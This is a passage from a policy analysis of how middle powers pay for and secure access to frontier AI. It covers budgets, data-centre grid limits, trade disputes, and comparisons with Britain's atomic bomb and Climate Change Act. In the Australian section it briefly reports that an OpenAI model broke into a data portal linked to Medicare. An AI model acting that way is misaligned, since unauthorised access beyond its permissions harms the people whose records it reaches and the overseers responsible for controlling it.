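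The government has acted faster on safety. In September OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health system, three months earlier. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into such breaches. He promised a regulator that would make frontier companies accept independent evaluation, keep their models secure and report incidents quickly, or face significant penalties (Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026)). The government had returned to mandatory rules eighteen months after Husic lost his job, in a different form and because of an incident that any voter could understand. The rules would let officials inspect a model without giving Australians a right to use it.

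The companies most want a concession on copyright. Information Age reported that in September the government was considering whether to let them train on Australian material if they signed deals with a substantial number of rights holders. Many artists want a deal with every rights holder. *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Labor as split. The treasury would lose little from such a concession, but it would hurt writers and musicians, who are good at getting public attention.

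Albanese is also asking developers for a lot in exchange for the same land and sunlight. Each minister has a condition to add, on electricity, water, artists' pay or safety tests, and a developer that faces too many will build elsewhere. If the government leaves guaranteed access until last, it may have nothing left to trade for it.

The American government may also undermine the trade. On 20 November President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, according to the Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media*. Countries could still buy the models, but their offers to host data centres would be much less attractive. Managed dependence assumes that the developer and the American government want roughly the same thing, but they want different things when it comes to building data centres abroad.

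### What five cases can support

The answers to the four questions look like this.

| Country | What brought AI to the leader | Who held it | What the state paid or conceded | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Leading researchers, then a trade war | Industry ministers, an AI minister from 2025, and Carney | C$2bn for computing power | The money outlived Trudeau, but the AI bill did not |
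| France | Macron's own interest, then Mistral | The president | Public investment, land, electricity, and pressure for looser EU rules | Support outlasted several prime ministers, with a new president due in 2027 |
| South Korea | AlphaGo's victory in 2016 | Successive presidents | 9.9tn won in the 2026 budget | Support through three changes of governing party |
| UAE | The rulers' plans for life after oil | The president's brother | $200bn, electricity and distance from China | The policy, under the same ruling family |
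| Australia | Offers of investment, the June cut-off and the Medicare breach | The prime minister's department from July 2026 | Little so far, with copyright under discussion | Husic's guardrails fell with him, and a different version returned |

The money column mixes budgets, promises and investments, so it can't be used to rank the five countries by effort. The other columns suggest that an official's job title matters less than whether that official can settle disputes between departments. Two of the countries appointed AI ministers, but a president, a prime minister or a president's brother made the costly decisions.

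The table also shows that little of the effort went into securing access. Canada, France and South Korea spent mainly on domestic capacity. The UAE paid the most for foreign technology and got chips but no guarantee of access to models. Australia has talked most openly about trading for access but has not yet completed a trade.

Five cases are enough to disprove a general claim. South Korea, for example, has supported AI across changes of party, so it is false that democracies cannot. But the five cases can't show how common such support is, because these countries were included for having leaders who did something noticeable. A country where equally good experts briefed a prime minister who then did nothing would not have made the list.

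Comparing these five countries also cannot establish which cause mattered. South Korea may have started early because of the AlphaGo match or because of Samsung. A comparison with Japan would help, because people there also follow Go closely and saw the same match. The five cases are not independent, since the UAE is financing a French data centre and American policy affects all five. A better study would choose countries by a fixed rule, perhaps taking all twenty jurisdictions in the survey by Schwab and colleagues, and would record what each government spent before and after its leader first took an interest in AI.

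## Budgets, electricity and trade: the domestic costs that compete with AI access

A government may spend little on AI because it doubts the technology's importance or because it has more urgent expenses. Budget papers, planning rules and trade records help to show which, because they record what ministers chose instead. Britain has recently faced all the main obstacles at once. Ireland and the Netherlands earlier ran short of electricity and land for data centres, before many leaders had thought about access to frontier AI.

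### The supercomputer that came back

In August 2024, a month after winning the election, Britain's Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of projects that the Conservatives had announced less than a year before. According to the BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*, £500 million of this was for AI computing power and £800 million was for an exascale supercomputer in Edinburgh, one that can do at least a billion billion calculations a second. Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation ‘is science’s HS2 moment’* (2024) reported that the University of Edinburgh had already put up a £31 million building for it.

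Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the supercomputer "did not exist in the first place", because the Conservatives had allocated no money to it. Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) describes his annoyance at having to apologise for the decision. He was defending himself, but if he was right, the project had a minister's attention but never any funding. A new chancellor can easily cancel an unfunded promise, because this takes nothing from any department's existing budget.

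Ten months later the government changed its mind. The June 2025 Spending Review, which set budgets for several years, included up to £750 million for an Edinburgh supercomputer, and Keir Starmer promised an extra £1 billion for AI computing (UK government, *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*). Compared with what the Conservatives had promised, this was slightly less for the supercomputer and twice as much for AI computing. By then the government had adopted an AI plan that called for more computing power, and a university with an empty building had good reason to keep lobbying, but it is hard to say which mattered more.

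The main loss was time. Construction had begun by 25 June 2026, according to EPCC's *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026), and the University of Edinburgh expects its builder to finish in December 2027, more than four years after the Conservatives' announcement.

The government now treats the machine partly as a matter of national security. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public funding body that will own it, had planned to buy the hardware by open tender for about £275 million before tax. In July, UKRI (2026) dropped the tender, citing new security guidance that exempts the contract from ordinary procurement law. This may protect the project from the next round of cuts, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check the price and delivery date.

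Even once it is running, the supercomputer will do little for Britain's access to frontier AI. It should be about 50 times more powerful than the current national machine, according to AJ Bell's *UK construction work starts on £750 million national supercomputer*, and scientists will use it to study extreme weather, cancer drugs and aircraft. It might run open-weight models, but owning it doesn't give Britain the right to use anyone's frontier model.

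### AI in the 2026 Budget

John Healey, Burnham's chancellor, presented his first Budget on 28 October 2026, while war in the Middle East was pushing up energy prices and the cost of government borrowing. The table lists Britain's main AI programmes alongside some of the other demands on the Treasury.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expanding AI computing power | £2bn in total, to 2030 |
| UKRI funding aimed at AI | £1.6bn in total, over four years |
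| Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500m in total |
| Support package for Ukraine | £10bn in total |
| Raising defence spending from about 2.3% to 2.5% of GDP, promised for 2027 | About £6bn a year |
| Extra debt interest, compared with the spring forecast | £14bn a year on average |
| Extra day-to-day money for the NHS in England, from the 2025 Spending Review | £29bn a year above inflation by 2028–29 |

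The AI figures come from the progress report on the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* and a UKRI announcement that UKPOL reproduces. They probably overlap, but even added together they come to only about £1 billion a year. The rise in debt interest since the spring, which appears in HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), is fourteen times that amount.

AI is therefore losing to other claims on the budget even though Britain can afford it. The £1 billion a year in the earlier insurance example would take one-fifteenth of the £15 billion margin by which Healey expects to meet his main borrowing rule in 2029–30. But every department has its own £1 billion proposal, and most can name the patients or soldiers who would benefit. The extra debt interest has also reduced that margin, and Healey ruled out broad tax rises and deep cuts to services, so he has few ways to pay for anything new.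 In *Public service spending*, an analysis for the Institute for Fiscal Studies, Snape (2026) finds that growth in departmental budgets is slowing while ministers' ambitions increase.

The fiscal rules may favour sovereign AI over access. Healey (2026) explained in *Budget 2026 speech* that taxes must cover day-to-day spending and that debt must fall as a share of GDP. His measure of debt subtracts financial assets such as shares, so when the Sovereign AI Unit buys a stake in a start-up, measured debt hardly changes unless the stake loses value. A supercomputer adds to debt but counts as investment, so taxes don't have to cover it. A contract for guaranteed use of a frontier model would probably count as day-to-day spending, so the chancellor would have to fund all of it from taxes or take the money from another service. Nobody has shown that these rules influenced a decision on AI, but they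 give officials a reason to prefer the start-up or the supercomputer even where the contract would protect the country better.

Multi-year funding is the usual way to protect projects that might lose out in an annual budget, and so far it has worked fairly well. The money that Rachel Reeves, Healey's predecessor, allocated in 2025 seems to have survived a change of prime minister and chancellor, whereas Labour dropped the Conservatives' unfunded supercomputer in its first summer in government. The 2027 Spending Review will be a harder test. The Institute for Government's *John Healey’s underwhelming budget punts big decisions into 2027* (2026) criticises Healey for postponing the difficult choices to that review. Experts who want money for AI access have until then to prepare a proposal.

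Ministers have also tried presenting AI as a way to improve services that voters already care about. Healey launched a £100 million scheme to buy research from British AI start-ups, and the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* lists shorter NHS waiting lists first among its aims. This framing secured money from a chancellor in a difficult year, but the money was for British suppliers and did nothing to guarantee access to the frontier models that their products may depend on.

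### Irish and Dutch limits on data centres

Electricity is harder to secure than £1 billion, because a new power line can take years to build no matter how much a government borrows. Ireland's Central Statistics Office estimates that data centres used 23% of the country's metered electricity in 2025, compared with 28% for all its homes. In 2015 their share was 5%, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data centres accounted for 23% of all Ireland's electricity usage last year*. Total consumption rose by 34% over the same decade, so data centres account for roughly three-quarters of the growth.

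Irish officials worried about blackouts. In November 2021, when data centres used about 14% of the country's electricity, the energy regulator told grid companies to consider whether each new data centre would be in an area already short of capacity, whether it could generate its own power, and whether it could cut consumption when supplies were tight. The grid operator, EirGrid, then largely stopped offering new connections around Dublin and expected this to last until 2028.

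Data centres' electricity consumption kept growing despite the limits. It reached 7,663 gigawatt hours in 2025, 10% more than the year before, presumably because sites that already had connection agreements kept filling up. A government that restricts new connections may therefore wait years for relief while turning away new projects, including any that a frontier developer might want to build.

In December 2025 Ireland's regulator replaced the near-ban on new data centres with conditions. A new data centre must provide generation or storage to match the power it requests, and must eventually meet 80% of its annual demand from additional Irish renewable energy. Ireland is again open to data centres, but only rich developers can easily afford to meet these conditions. The 2025 electricity consumption figures are too early to show whether developers will pay to do so.

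The Netherlands restricted data centres when they used far less of its power. Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer stopped approving new sites for a year in 2019 because they were short of land and grid capacity. In February 2022, after a fierce dispute over Meta's plan for a very large site in the farming town of Zeewolde, the national government froze permits for the largest data centres, those covering more than 10 hectares and drawing at least 70 megawatts. Ministers said such sites used too much renewable energy relative to their benefits to Dutch society and the economy. Meta abandoned the project that year, and in 2024 a lasting national rule confined new sites of this size to two areas in the north.

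Data centres used only about 3% of Dutch electricity when ministers imposed the freeze, a much smaller share than in Ireland. This suggests that the visibility of one project, and doubt about who gains from it, can matter as much as total power use. The Zeewolde data centre would have served an American social media company's users across Europe. Guaranteed access for Dutch hospitals would have helped address the doubt about who gains, but the building would have been just as visible to its neighbours.

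### Britain's offer to host communities

British data centres use about 2.5% of the country's electricity. In *Data centres*, a briefing for MPs, Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026) expect their consumption to rise fourfold by 2030, which would bring their share to about 9% if other demand stayed the same. The government wants 6 gigawatts of AI data centres by then, but the country now has only about 2 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds. At the price Woodward and Rogoyski give, building the 4-gigawatt difference would cost about $160 billion, and private investors would presumably pay most of it.

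Ministers first tried to deal with the shortage of grid capacity. In the November 2025 Budget, they asked the technology department to remove speculative projects from the grid connection queue and favour the most "strategic and credible" ones, according to PublicTechnology's *DSIT to deliver datacentre plan* (2025). They have designated five AI Growth Zones, where data centres get faster connections and lower energy bills. They also told councils to give substantial weight to the national need for data centres, and let developers take large projects to a minister instead of the council.

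These measures help a developer get permission but give local people no reason to welcome the result. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), published in October amid growing opposition, sets tests for developers. A "strategic" data centre that wants government help must agree a Local Benefit Plan, which pays for things like transport, parks and town centres in proportion to the size of the site. The data centre must also cover the energy costs it creates, use water sparingly, offer apprenticeships and, where practical, send its waste heat to nearby homes or hospitals. In return, it can get a grid connection sooner. An "exceptionally strategic" data centre may run its own gas turbines while it waits to be connected, which will be hard to reconcile with Britain's climate targets.

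The Treasury also argues that data centres could lower other people's electricity bills by sharing the fixed cost of the grid among more users. This depends on how much new infrastructure the data centres need. Suppose, for illustration, that the system has fixed costs of £20 billion a year and supplies 300 million megawatt hours, or about £67 of fixed cost per megawatt hour. If data centres bought another 30 million megawatt hours and needed no new lines or power stations, the figure would fall to about £61. If they required more than £2 billion a year of new equipment and did not pay for it separately, everyone else's bills would rise. The chancellor says the grid "has not kept pace with demand", so higher bills are a serious possibility, and the test on energy costs therefore matters more than the one on parks.

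There are also few jobs on offer. Clark and colleagues give the example of a £10 billion campus in Blyth, in north-east England, that should create 400 permanent jobs on site, or one for every £25 million. Construction creates more jobs, but only for a few years.

The covenant is too new to have measurable results. It is voluntary for data centres that don't want the government's help, and *Data Centre Covenant* (Woollacott, 2026) questions whether it will make much difference. A fair test would compare how councils and residents respond to similar projects with and without a Local Benefit Plan.

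The covenant is nevertheless unusual because the Treasury made the case for access. It estimated that Britain needs the 6 gigawatts partly to have "secure access to AI models locally", and warned that the NHS and the armed forces could not rely entirely on infrastructure abroad. Local data centres would help if the world ran short of computing power, but they would not protect Britain against another American cut-off. So far, the Treasury has also not required developers to guarantee supply to British customers in exchange for faster connections.

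That half is also expensive. Chatham House thinks energy may give middle powers more leverage in AI than anything else they have, and points to cheap fuel in the Gulf and the cool climates of Canada, Sweden and Finland. Britain has much less to offer. Clark and colleagues cite a finding that powering a data centre there costs four times as much as in the United States, and gas prices have nearly tripled since February. Healey's Budget prioritised cheaper energy for households and existing businesses.

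### A technology deal caught up in tax and food

The UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal, signed during President Trump's state visit in September 2025, drew AI into an older trade dispute. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes the deal as an informal memorandum covering nuclear energy, quantum technology, joint AI research, common standards and the export of data centres and AI models. American companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal, including £22 billion from Microsoft and £5 billion from Google, according to Neowin's *US halts £31 billion UK tech prosperity deal*.

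IT Pro's *UK's 'Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* explains that the memorandum made all this depend on "substantive progress" in wider trade talks. Washington could therefore hold up AI cooperation to seek unrelated concessions, and British officials confirmed that it paused the deal in December 2025. ARY News' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* reports three American complaints: Britain's online safety rules, its digital services tax and its restrictions on food imports.

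The pause came weeks after Reeves kept the digital services tax in her Budget, according to City AM's *US puts UK tech deal on ice after Budget digital tax move*. The timing suggests that the tax was the cause, but China Daily reports that an unnamed official told the *Financial Times* it was not the main issue. The other two complaints would be at least as hard to settle. Britain bans chlorine-washed chicken and hormone-treated beef, and any minister who offered to admit them would face opposition from farmers and shoppers for reasons unrelated to AI. Relaxing the online safety rules would anger parents. The technology secretary could not make any of these concessions alone.

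The digital services tax takes 2% of what large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It raises about £800 million a year, nearly as much as Britain's main AI programmes cost. Repeal would cost the Treasury that revenue every year. The companies' £31 billion equals 39 years of the tax, but they would spend it once, on assets they would own, rather than pay it to the Treasury.

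To replace the lost revenue, the investment would have to generate extra tax worth about 2.6% of its value each year. That is plausible if none of the investment would have happened otherwise. If the companies would have built three-quarters of it anyway, the remaining quarter would have to yield over 10% a year, which is much less likely. Kirkwood reports that companies have since abandoned some of the pledges, and OpenAI pulled out in April 2026.

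The American threats have grown since then. Talks restarted in February 2026 but made no headway on the tax or online safety. In April, Trump threatened high tariffs on British goods if Britain kept the tax (Pietsch, 2026, *Trump Threatens High Tariffs on UK Over Digital Services Tax*). By August the threatened rate was 100%, and Washington insisted it was not bluffing. *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026) describes Britain beginning to give way. The government said it would discuss the tax, though reportedly with the aim of replacing it once a global system exists.

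British manufacturers have more at stake in the dispute than AI companies do. Britain sells the United States about £60 billion of goods a year, and business groups warn that the dispute could cost manufacturers billions (Koopman, 2026, *UK firms ‘bracing for change’ as Trump revives tariff threat*). If Burnham gives up the tax, he will probably do it to protect car and drug exports, and any benefit to AI will be incidental.

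Giving up the digital services tax would also hurt the prime minister politically. Chatham House's *Putting the Digital Services Tax on the table in US negotiations* (2025) notes that the tax may be popular at home. In September 2026 campaigners urged him to keep it and extend it to AI companies, in a letter published in Tax Justice UK's *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026). Extending the tax would make the government's main bargaining chip more valuable, but it would also tax the companies whose models Britain wants.

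Canada's experience is a reason to be careful about withdrawing a digital services tax before a trade deal is reached. Trump threatened to end trade talks unless Canada withdrew its tax, and Mark Carney agreed to do so in 2025. But by January 2026 the talks had largely stalled, according to Law360's *Digital Services Taxes May Give Leverage In US Trade Deals* (2026). Carney had already given up the tax, so he could no longer use it as leverage. A government that wanted to use such a tax to secure AI access could instead suspend it one year at a time, for as long as its firms and agencies kept the access they were promised.

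At the end of October 2026 the tax was still in force and the deal had only partly revived. Even a full revival would secure less than the deal's name suggests, because an informal memorandum does not oblige the United States to supply anything. Britain has so far made no concessions on tax revenue, food standards or online safety in exchange for the deal, and has received very little from it.

### Jobs

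Fear of unemployment affects AI adoption more directly than it affects access, and it matters less in countries that are short of workers, such as Japan. Elsewhere, ministers who favour AI tend to respond by promising new jobs. The British government said that a growth zone in the north-east, announced with the American deal, could create 5,000 jobs, according to Capacity's *US ices out the UK*. But a redundant accountant in another region could not take most of these jobs.

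A finance ministry also has reason to worry about the cost of unemployment. Britain's welfare spending was already forecast to rise from £332.9 billion in 2025–26 to £406.9 billion in 2030–31, according to Newswav's *Spring statement 2026* (2026). Following Leicht's advice to accept higher unemployment for a while would add to that. If the rate rose from 5% to 8% in a workforce of about 36 million, roughly 1.1 million more people would be out of work. If each cost the Treasury £10,000 a year in benefits and lost tax, the total would be £11 billion, nearly three-quarters of Healey's £15 billion margin. Higher productivity might eventually repay this, but the government would have to pay the benefits first.

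The remedies tried so far mostly involve gathering more evidence or choosing where to adopt AI first. Healey offered to open Britain's AI Economics Institute to cooperation with other G7 countries, which could give ministers better evidence about who is losing work and why. His public services scheme starts in places such as the NHS, where waiting lists are long and a tool that saves a doctor's time is less likely to put the doctor out of work. There is no evidence yet that either measure makes ministers or voters more willing to accept adoption elsewhere.

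If ministers slow adoption to protect jobs, they will also weaken the case for paying for access. Fewer firms would rely on frontier models and lobby the Treasury to keep access secure.

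## Two historical comparisons: the British bomb and the Climate Change Act

Most of the AI commitments that cost governments large sums date from 2025 or 2026. Outside South Korea, few have faced a change of governing party, and most of the larger payments are not yet due. Older policies can show what happens later. Britain decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1947, after its closest ally stopped sharing the technology, and still has nuclear weapons. In 2008 Parliament passed the Climate Change Act, which sets emissions limits decades ahead, and the Conservatives now promise to repeal it. Both cases come from one country and are famous partly because the policies lasted, so they can suggest how support survives but not how often it does.

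### How two physicists reached Churchill

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that an atomic bomb would need between 1 and 10 kilograms of uranium-235, not the tons that other scientists had assumed. They had no access to ministers. Their colleague Mark Oliphant sent their memorandum to Sir Henry Tizard, who ran the government's scientific committee on air warfare, and Tizard had another physicist set up a group to examine it. Frisch and Peierls could not join the group because they were refugees, and served only as consultants, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*.

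This group, the MAUD Committee, reported in summer 1941 that a bomb was possible. According to an extract published by the Nuclear Museum, it estimated that 25 lb of active material would do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT, and that a plant producing enough for three bombs a month would cost about £5 million. On 30 August, seventeen months after the memorandum, Churchill referred the matter to his military chiefs. He wrote that he was "quite content with the existing explosives" but felt he should not stand in the way of improvement. The chiefs recommended immediate action. The historian Ruane (2019) thinks Churchill approved the project because he loved science fiction and applying science to war, and above all because he dreaded a German bomb.

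As Haas expects of experts inside government, the committee turned an alarming idea into numbers that a leader could act on. Its cost estimate was far too low, and Britain later spent more than £100 million before it had a bomb ready for the air force. A government that asks for an early estimate of the cost of AI access should probably expect a large error too. Churchill was also deciding in wartime, when no treasury could insist on a business case.

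### Promises that did not bind Congress

In 1941 the British project was larger and more advanced than the American one. The United States offered to combine them that August, and British officials did not reply. American spending soon left Britain behind. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that the country would soon have little to contribute to a merger. Churchill and Roosevelt merged the projects in August 1943, with Britain as the junior partner, and a year later they signed a paper promising to keep cooperating after the war.

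Roosevelt died in April 1945, and the paper did not bind his successor. American officials could not find their copy, which someone had apparently filed with papers on naval guns. In August 1946 President Truman signed the McMahon Act, which banned sharing nuclear secrets even with allies. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before. The arrest of a British physicist for espionage while Congress was debating the bill had made matters worse.

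Senator Brien McMahon, who wrote the law, later complained that nobody had told his committee about the wartime agreements. Churchill read McMahon's statement to the Commons in February 1952 (*Foreign Affairs*, in Hansard, Parliament's official record). A middle power that relies on an informal memorandum with Washington, as Britain does in its technology deal, runs a similar risk. A treaty approved by the Senate would be safer but much harder to get.

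Anderson's warning supports Leicht's case for bargaining early. But in 1941 Britain had knowledge the United States wanted, and few middle powers today can offer an American AI developer anything comparable.

### The decision of January 1947

In August 1945, the month after he became prime minister, Clement Attlee wrote to ministers that "the time is short". *Wasn't Attlee wrong?*, a discussion on the website LessWrong, reproduces his memorandum, and one participant calls it "incredibly relevant" to artificial general intelligence. But Attlee's government then moved in small steps. It announced a research establishment in October. In December, before anyone had formally decided to make a bomb, the secret ministerial committee GEN 75 approved a plant to make plutonium for fifteen bombs a year, at a cost of about £20 million.

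In October 1946 the committee GEN 75 considered building a second plant, to enrich uranium, that would cost £30–40 million. It was about to refuse because of the cost when Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, arrived late. He complained about how the American secretary of state had just talked to him, and said, "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it." The only source for this story is a scientific adviser who recalled it 36 years later. *The Nuclear Certificate*, the historian Peter Hennessy's introduction to a collection of Cabinet papers, notes that Bevin's words appear nowhere in the committee's records. If the story is accurate, national pride overcame an objection about cost that technical advice had failed to overcome.

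The formal decision came on 8 January 1947, a week after the McMahon Act took effect. Attlee took it to a new committee, GEN 163, which met only once. According to *What's the Context?* (2022), from the British government's history blog, the ministers present knew the country could not afford the project, and it was "no coincidence" that spending ministers were absent. The chancellor, Hugh Dalton, had sat on GEN 75 but was not at this meeting. Attlee also kept the full Cabinet out.

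Churchill had been just as secretive during the war. He refused to consult even the ministers for the army, navy and air force. Hennessy finds that in early 1945 the King's private secretary knew far more about the bomb than anyone in the War Cabinet except Churchill and Anderson.

Between 1946 and 1953 Britain spent about £72 million on producing nuclear material, £27 million on research and £9.5 million on the weapon itself. The total of about £108 million averaged nearly £14 million a year, a little over 2% of the £600 million Britain spent on defence in 1948. Leicht's frontier AI project would take about ten times that share of its founding members' defence spending. The British total understates the cost of the bomb because it leaves out the aircraft to carry it. Even so, Attlee could fit the bomb into existing budgets without a public argument, which no coalition could do with $500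 billion.

### Why Churchill kept it

Parliament learned of the project on 12 May 1948, when the defence minister said in answer to a question that Britain was developing "all types of modern weapons, including atomic weapons". He refused to give more detail (Hansard (1948)). The following year the Labour MP Emrys Hughes asked what more the government would spend on the bomb, and the minister offered him a copy of the 1948 answer. Hughes replied that the chancellor was asking every department to save money, and suggested that the savings start with the bomb (Hansard (1949)).

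Churchill returned to office in October 1951 and was amazed to find that Labour had hidden a £100 million budget for the bomb. He told the Commons that Parliament should have known, and that the Conservatives would have supported the project anyway. Attlee replied that Churchill's own scientific adviser had been fully informed. Churchill continued both the project and the secrecy. In October 1952, weeks after the first successful test, Hughes asked him to allow more parliamentary control of the spending. Churchill replied that he was "content to be guided by the precedent" set by Labour (Hansard (1952)). In 1956 a Conservative minister still refused to tell Hughes the cost (Hansard (1956)).

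The project was easy to keep because by 1951 the factories were built, most of the money was spent and the test was a year away, so cancelling would have saved little. Both parties also wanted Britain to remain a great power. If Churchill was telling the truth about Conservative support, Labour did not need secrecy to get the bomb past the opposition. Secrecy was more useful against critics on Labour's own side, such as Hughes, and against a chancellor who might have proposed other uses for the money.

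### Eleven years without American help

The 1952 test did not restore cooperation. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb a month later, and Britain was behind again. McMahon had said that a British explosion might be a reason to consider "rethinking the entire situation", but his law remained in force. Britain successfully tested its own hydrogen bomb design in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In 1958 Congress amended the law, and the two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement.

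Supporters of a national AI model could plausibly argue that Britain regained access by proving that it could manage alone. But Sputnik had also made Washington keener on capable allies, and one case isn't enough to separate the two explanations. Britain's own programme got it better terms, but it still came to depend on the United States. In 1960 it agreed to buy an American missile, Skybolt, which the Americans abandoned two years later, and it then had to negotiate for another, Polaris.

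Like Britain, Canada took part in the wartime project and was shut out by the McMahon Act, but it never built a bomb. An ally's refusal therefore doesn't determine what a government does next. Britain had ministers who already wanted the weapon, and scientists returning from America who knew much of how to make it.

There are several reasons to doubt that AI would follow the same course:

- **Length of the refusal.** The McMahon Act was a statute, and Attlee had no reason to expect a quick repeal. The American order of June 2026 lasted eighteen days.
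- **Speed.** The technology that Britain tested in 1952 was seven years old but could still destroy a city. A seven-year-old AI model would be of little use against an attacker with a new one.
- **Ownership.** Attlee's scientists were civil servants on civil service pay, and the engineer who built the factories accepted far less than his old employer offered. A government that wants frontier AI has to buy it from private companies or outbid them for staff, for which Leicht allows $65 billion.
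- **Secrecy.** Ministers could bury the cost of a bomb in a department's accounts. A large data centre needs planning permission and a grid connection, and its neighbours will notice it.

Secrecy is also a poor model for a democracy, even where it is possible. It protected the bomb project from cancellation, but it would have protected a bad one just as well. A government can keep the price in a supply contract confidential and still tell Parliament what the contract is for.

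### The Big Ask

The campaign for a climate law worked in public from the start. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, launched the Big Ask in May 2005 with Thom Yorke, the singer of Radiohead, to call for a law requiring the government to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 3% every year. According to lgonza's evaluation of ControlAI, which uses the Big Ask as a comparison, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs and more than 100 organisations joined a supporting coalition. In the Commons, 412 MPs (64%) signed a motion in support. The government announced a climate bill in November 2006, eighteen months after the launch.

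Signing such a motion requires almost nothing of an MP, so the letters and signatures alone probably don't explain the result. David Cameron, who became Conservative leader in December 2005, wanted to show that his party had changed and also called for a climate bill. That made it risky for Labour to refuse. The Treasury had commissioned the economist Nicholas Stern to study the economics of climate change. About two weeks before the announcement, he reported that unchecked climate change could cost at least 5% of global GDP a year, while action to limit it would cost around 1%. Experts on AI access have no estimate with similar standing inside a finance ministry.

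In October 2008, during a financial crisis, the Commons passed the Climate Change Bill by 463 votes to 3. The vote was less of a sacrifice than it looked, because the main target was 42 years away and the law did not itself close a power station or raise a tax. Most of the hard decisions would fall to later ministers, many of whom were not yet in Parliament.

### Carbon budgets and a watchdog

The Climate Change Act created carbon budgets, which cap the country's total emissions over five years, so that one cold winter or year of strong economic growth does not put the government in breach of the law. Campaigners had wanted annual targets. Ministers must set each budget about twelve years before it begins. The Act originally required emissions in 2050 to be 80% below their 1990 level. An independent body, now called the Climate Change Committee, recommends the budgets and reports to Parliament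 every year on progress, and ministers must reply.

The Climate Change Act constrained governments that found it inconvenient. In 2011 the Treasury and the business department resisted a strict carbon budget for 2023 to 2027. The coalition government adopted it but promised a review, and in 2014 left it unchanged. In 2019 Theresa May's Conservative government followed the committee's advice and raised the 2050 target to net zero, which requires the country to remove as much greenhouse gas as it emits. The Commons approved the change without a vote. After campaigners sued, the High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets were unlawful.

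Ministers could still retreat on individual policies. In 2023 Rishi Sunak delayed a ban on new petrol cars by five years while keeping the legal target. British emissions have roughly halved since 1990, but they were falling before 2008, and much of the later drop came from closing coal power stations. It is hard to say how much of the fall the Act caused, but it clearly gave the committee, the courts and campaigners regular occasions to challenge reluctant ministers.

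### The promise to repeal it

In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised to repeal the Act if her party won a majority at the next general election. Ward (2025), in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*, criticised her reasons. She has since made the promise harder to abandon. On 27 November 2026, eighteen years after the Act became law, she announced that every Conservative candidate must sign a "covenant" to support repealing it and dropping the 2050 target. Self (2026), in *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign ‘covenant’ on leaving ECHR and scrapping net zero*, reports that the rule covers sitting MPs and shadow cabinet members.

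Badenoch called the law "Labour's Climate Change Act", although most of her party's MPs had supported it and a Conservative government had set the net zero target. She said she didn't want MPs complaining after the election that they hadn't known the policy, which suggests she expects some of them to dislike it. Reform UK also campaigned against net zero in 2024.

The Act is still in force, and the election may not come until 2029. It has survived many budgets, seven changes of prime minister and two changes of governing party, so it easily passes the duration test. But the agreement between the main parties broke down after seventeen years. No British Parliament can bind the next one, so a party with a majority can repeal the Act like any other. The Act does make retreat slow and public, since ministers who want to abolish the target or the committee must ask Parliament. Burnham's successor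 could close the AI Security Institute without asking Parliament.

### What an AI law could borrow

A statute for the institute would be the easiest part to copy. It would cost almost nothing and could require an annual report on Britain's dependence on foreign AI and a reply from the prime minister. But the institute would still lack one of the climate committee's advantages, which is being able to measure emissions without an American company's permission.

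Legal targets would be harder to write for access to frontier AI than for emissions, because access has no common unit like the tonne. One possible substitute is the number of days a hospital, bank or government department could keep working after losing its American models. Engineers could test that, and a minister could set a minimum. A target twelve years ahead would make little sense when nobody knows what the models will be able to do in two. Even the Big Ask, a fast campaign by the standards of legislation, took three and a half years from launch to law, about as long as the time between the release of ChatGPT and the June 2026 cut-off.

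A target could also cover only what Britain controls. Ministers can make hospitals keep a fallback AI model, much as they can close a coal power station, but Parliament cannot order the US government to allow a sale. The Act is therefore a better precedent for the binding safety rules ControlAI wants, or for domestic preparation, than for an access deal.

The 2008 vote would be the least useful part of the Climate Change Act to copy. A prime minister could probably win a large cross-party majority for making Britain resilient to an AI cut-off by 2040, if the bill left others to pay for it. The climate law became costly only when later governments had to meet its carbon budgets, and we would learn little about buy-in from a similar AI law until a chancellor had to pay for the first hospital's backup.
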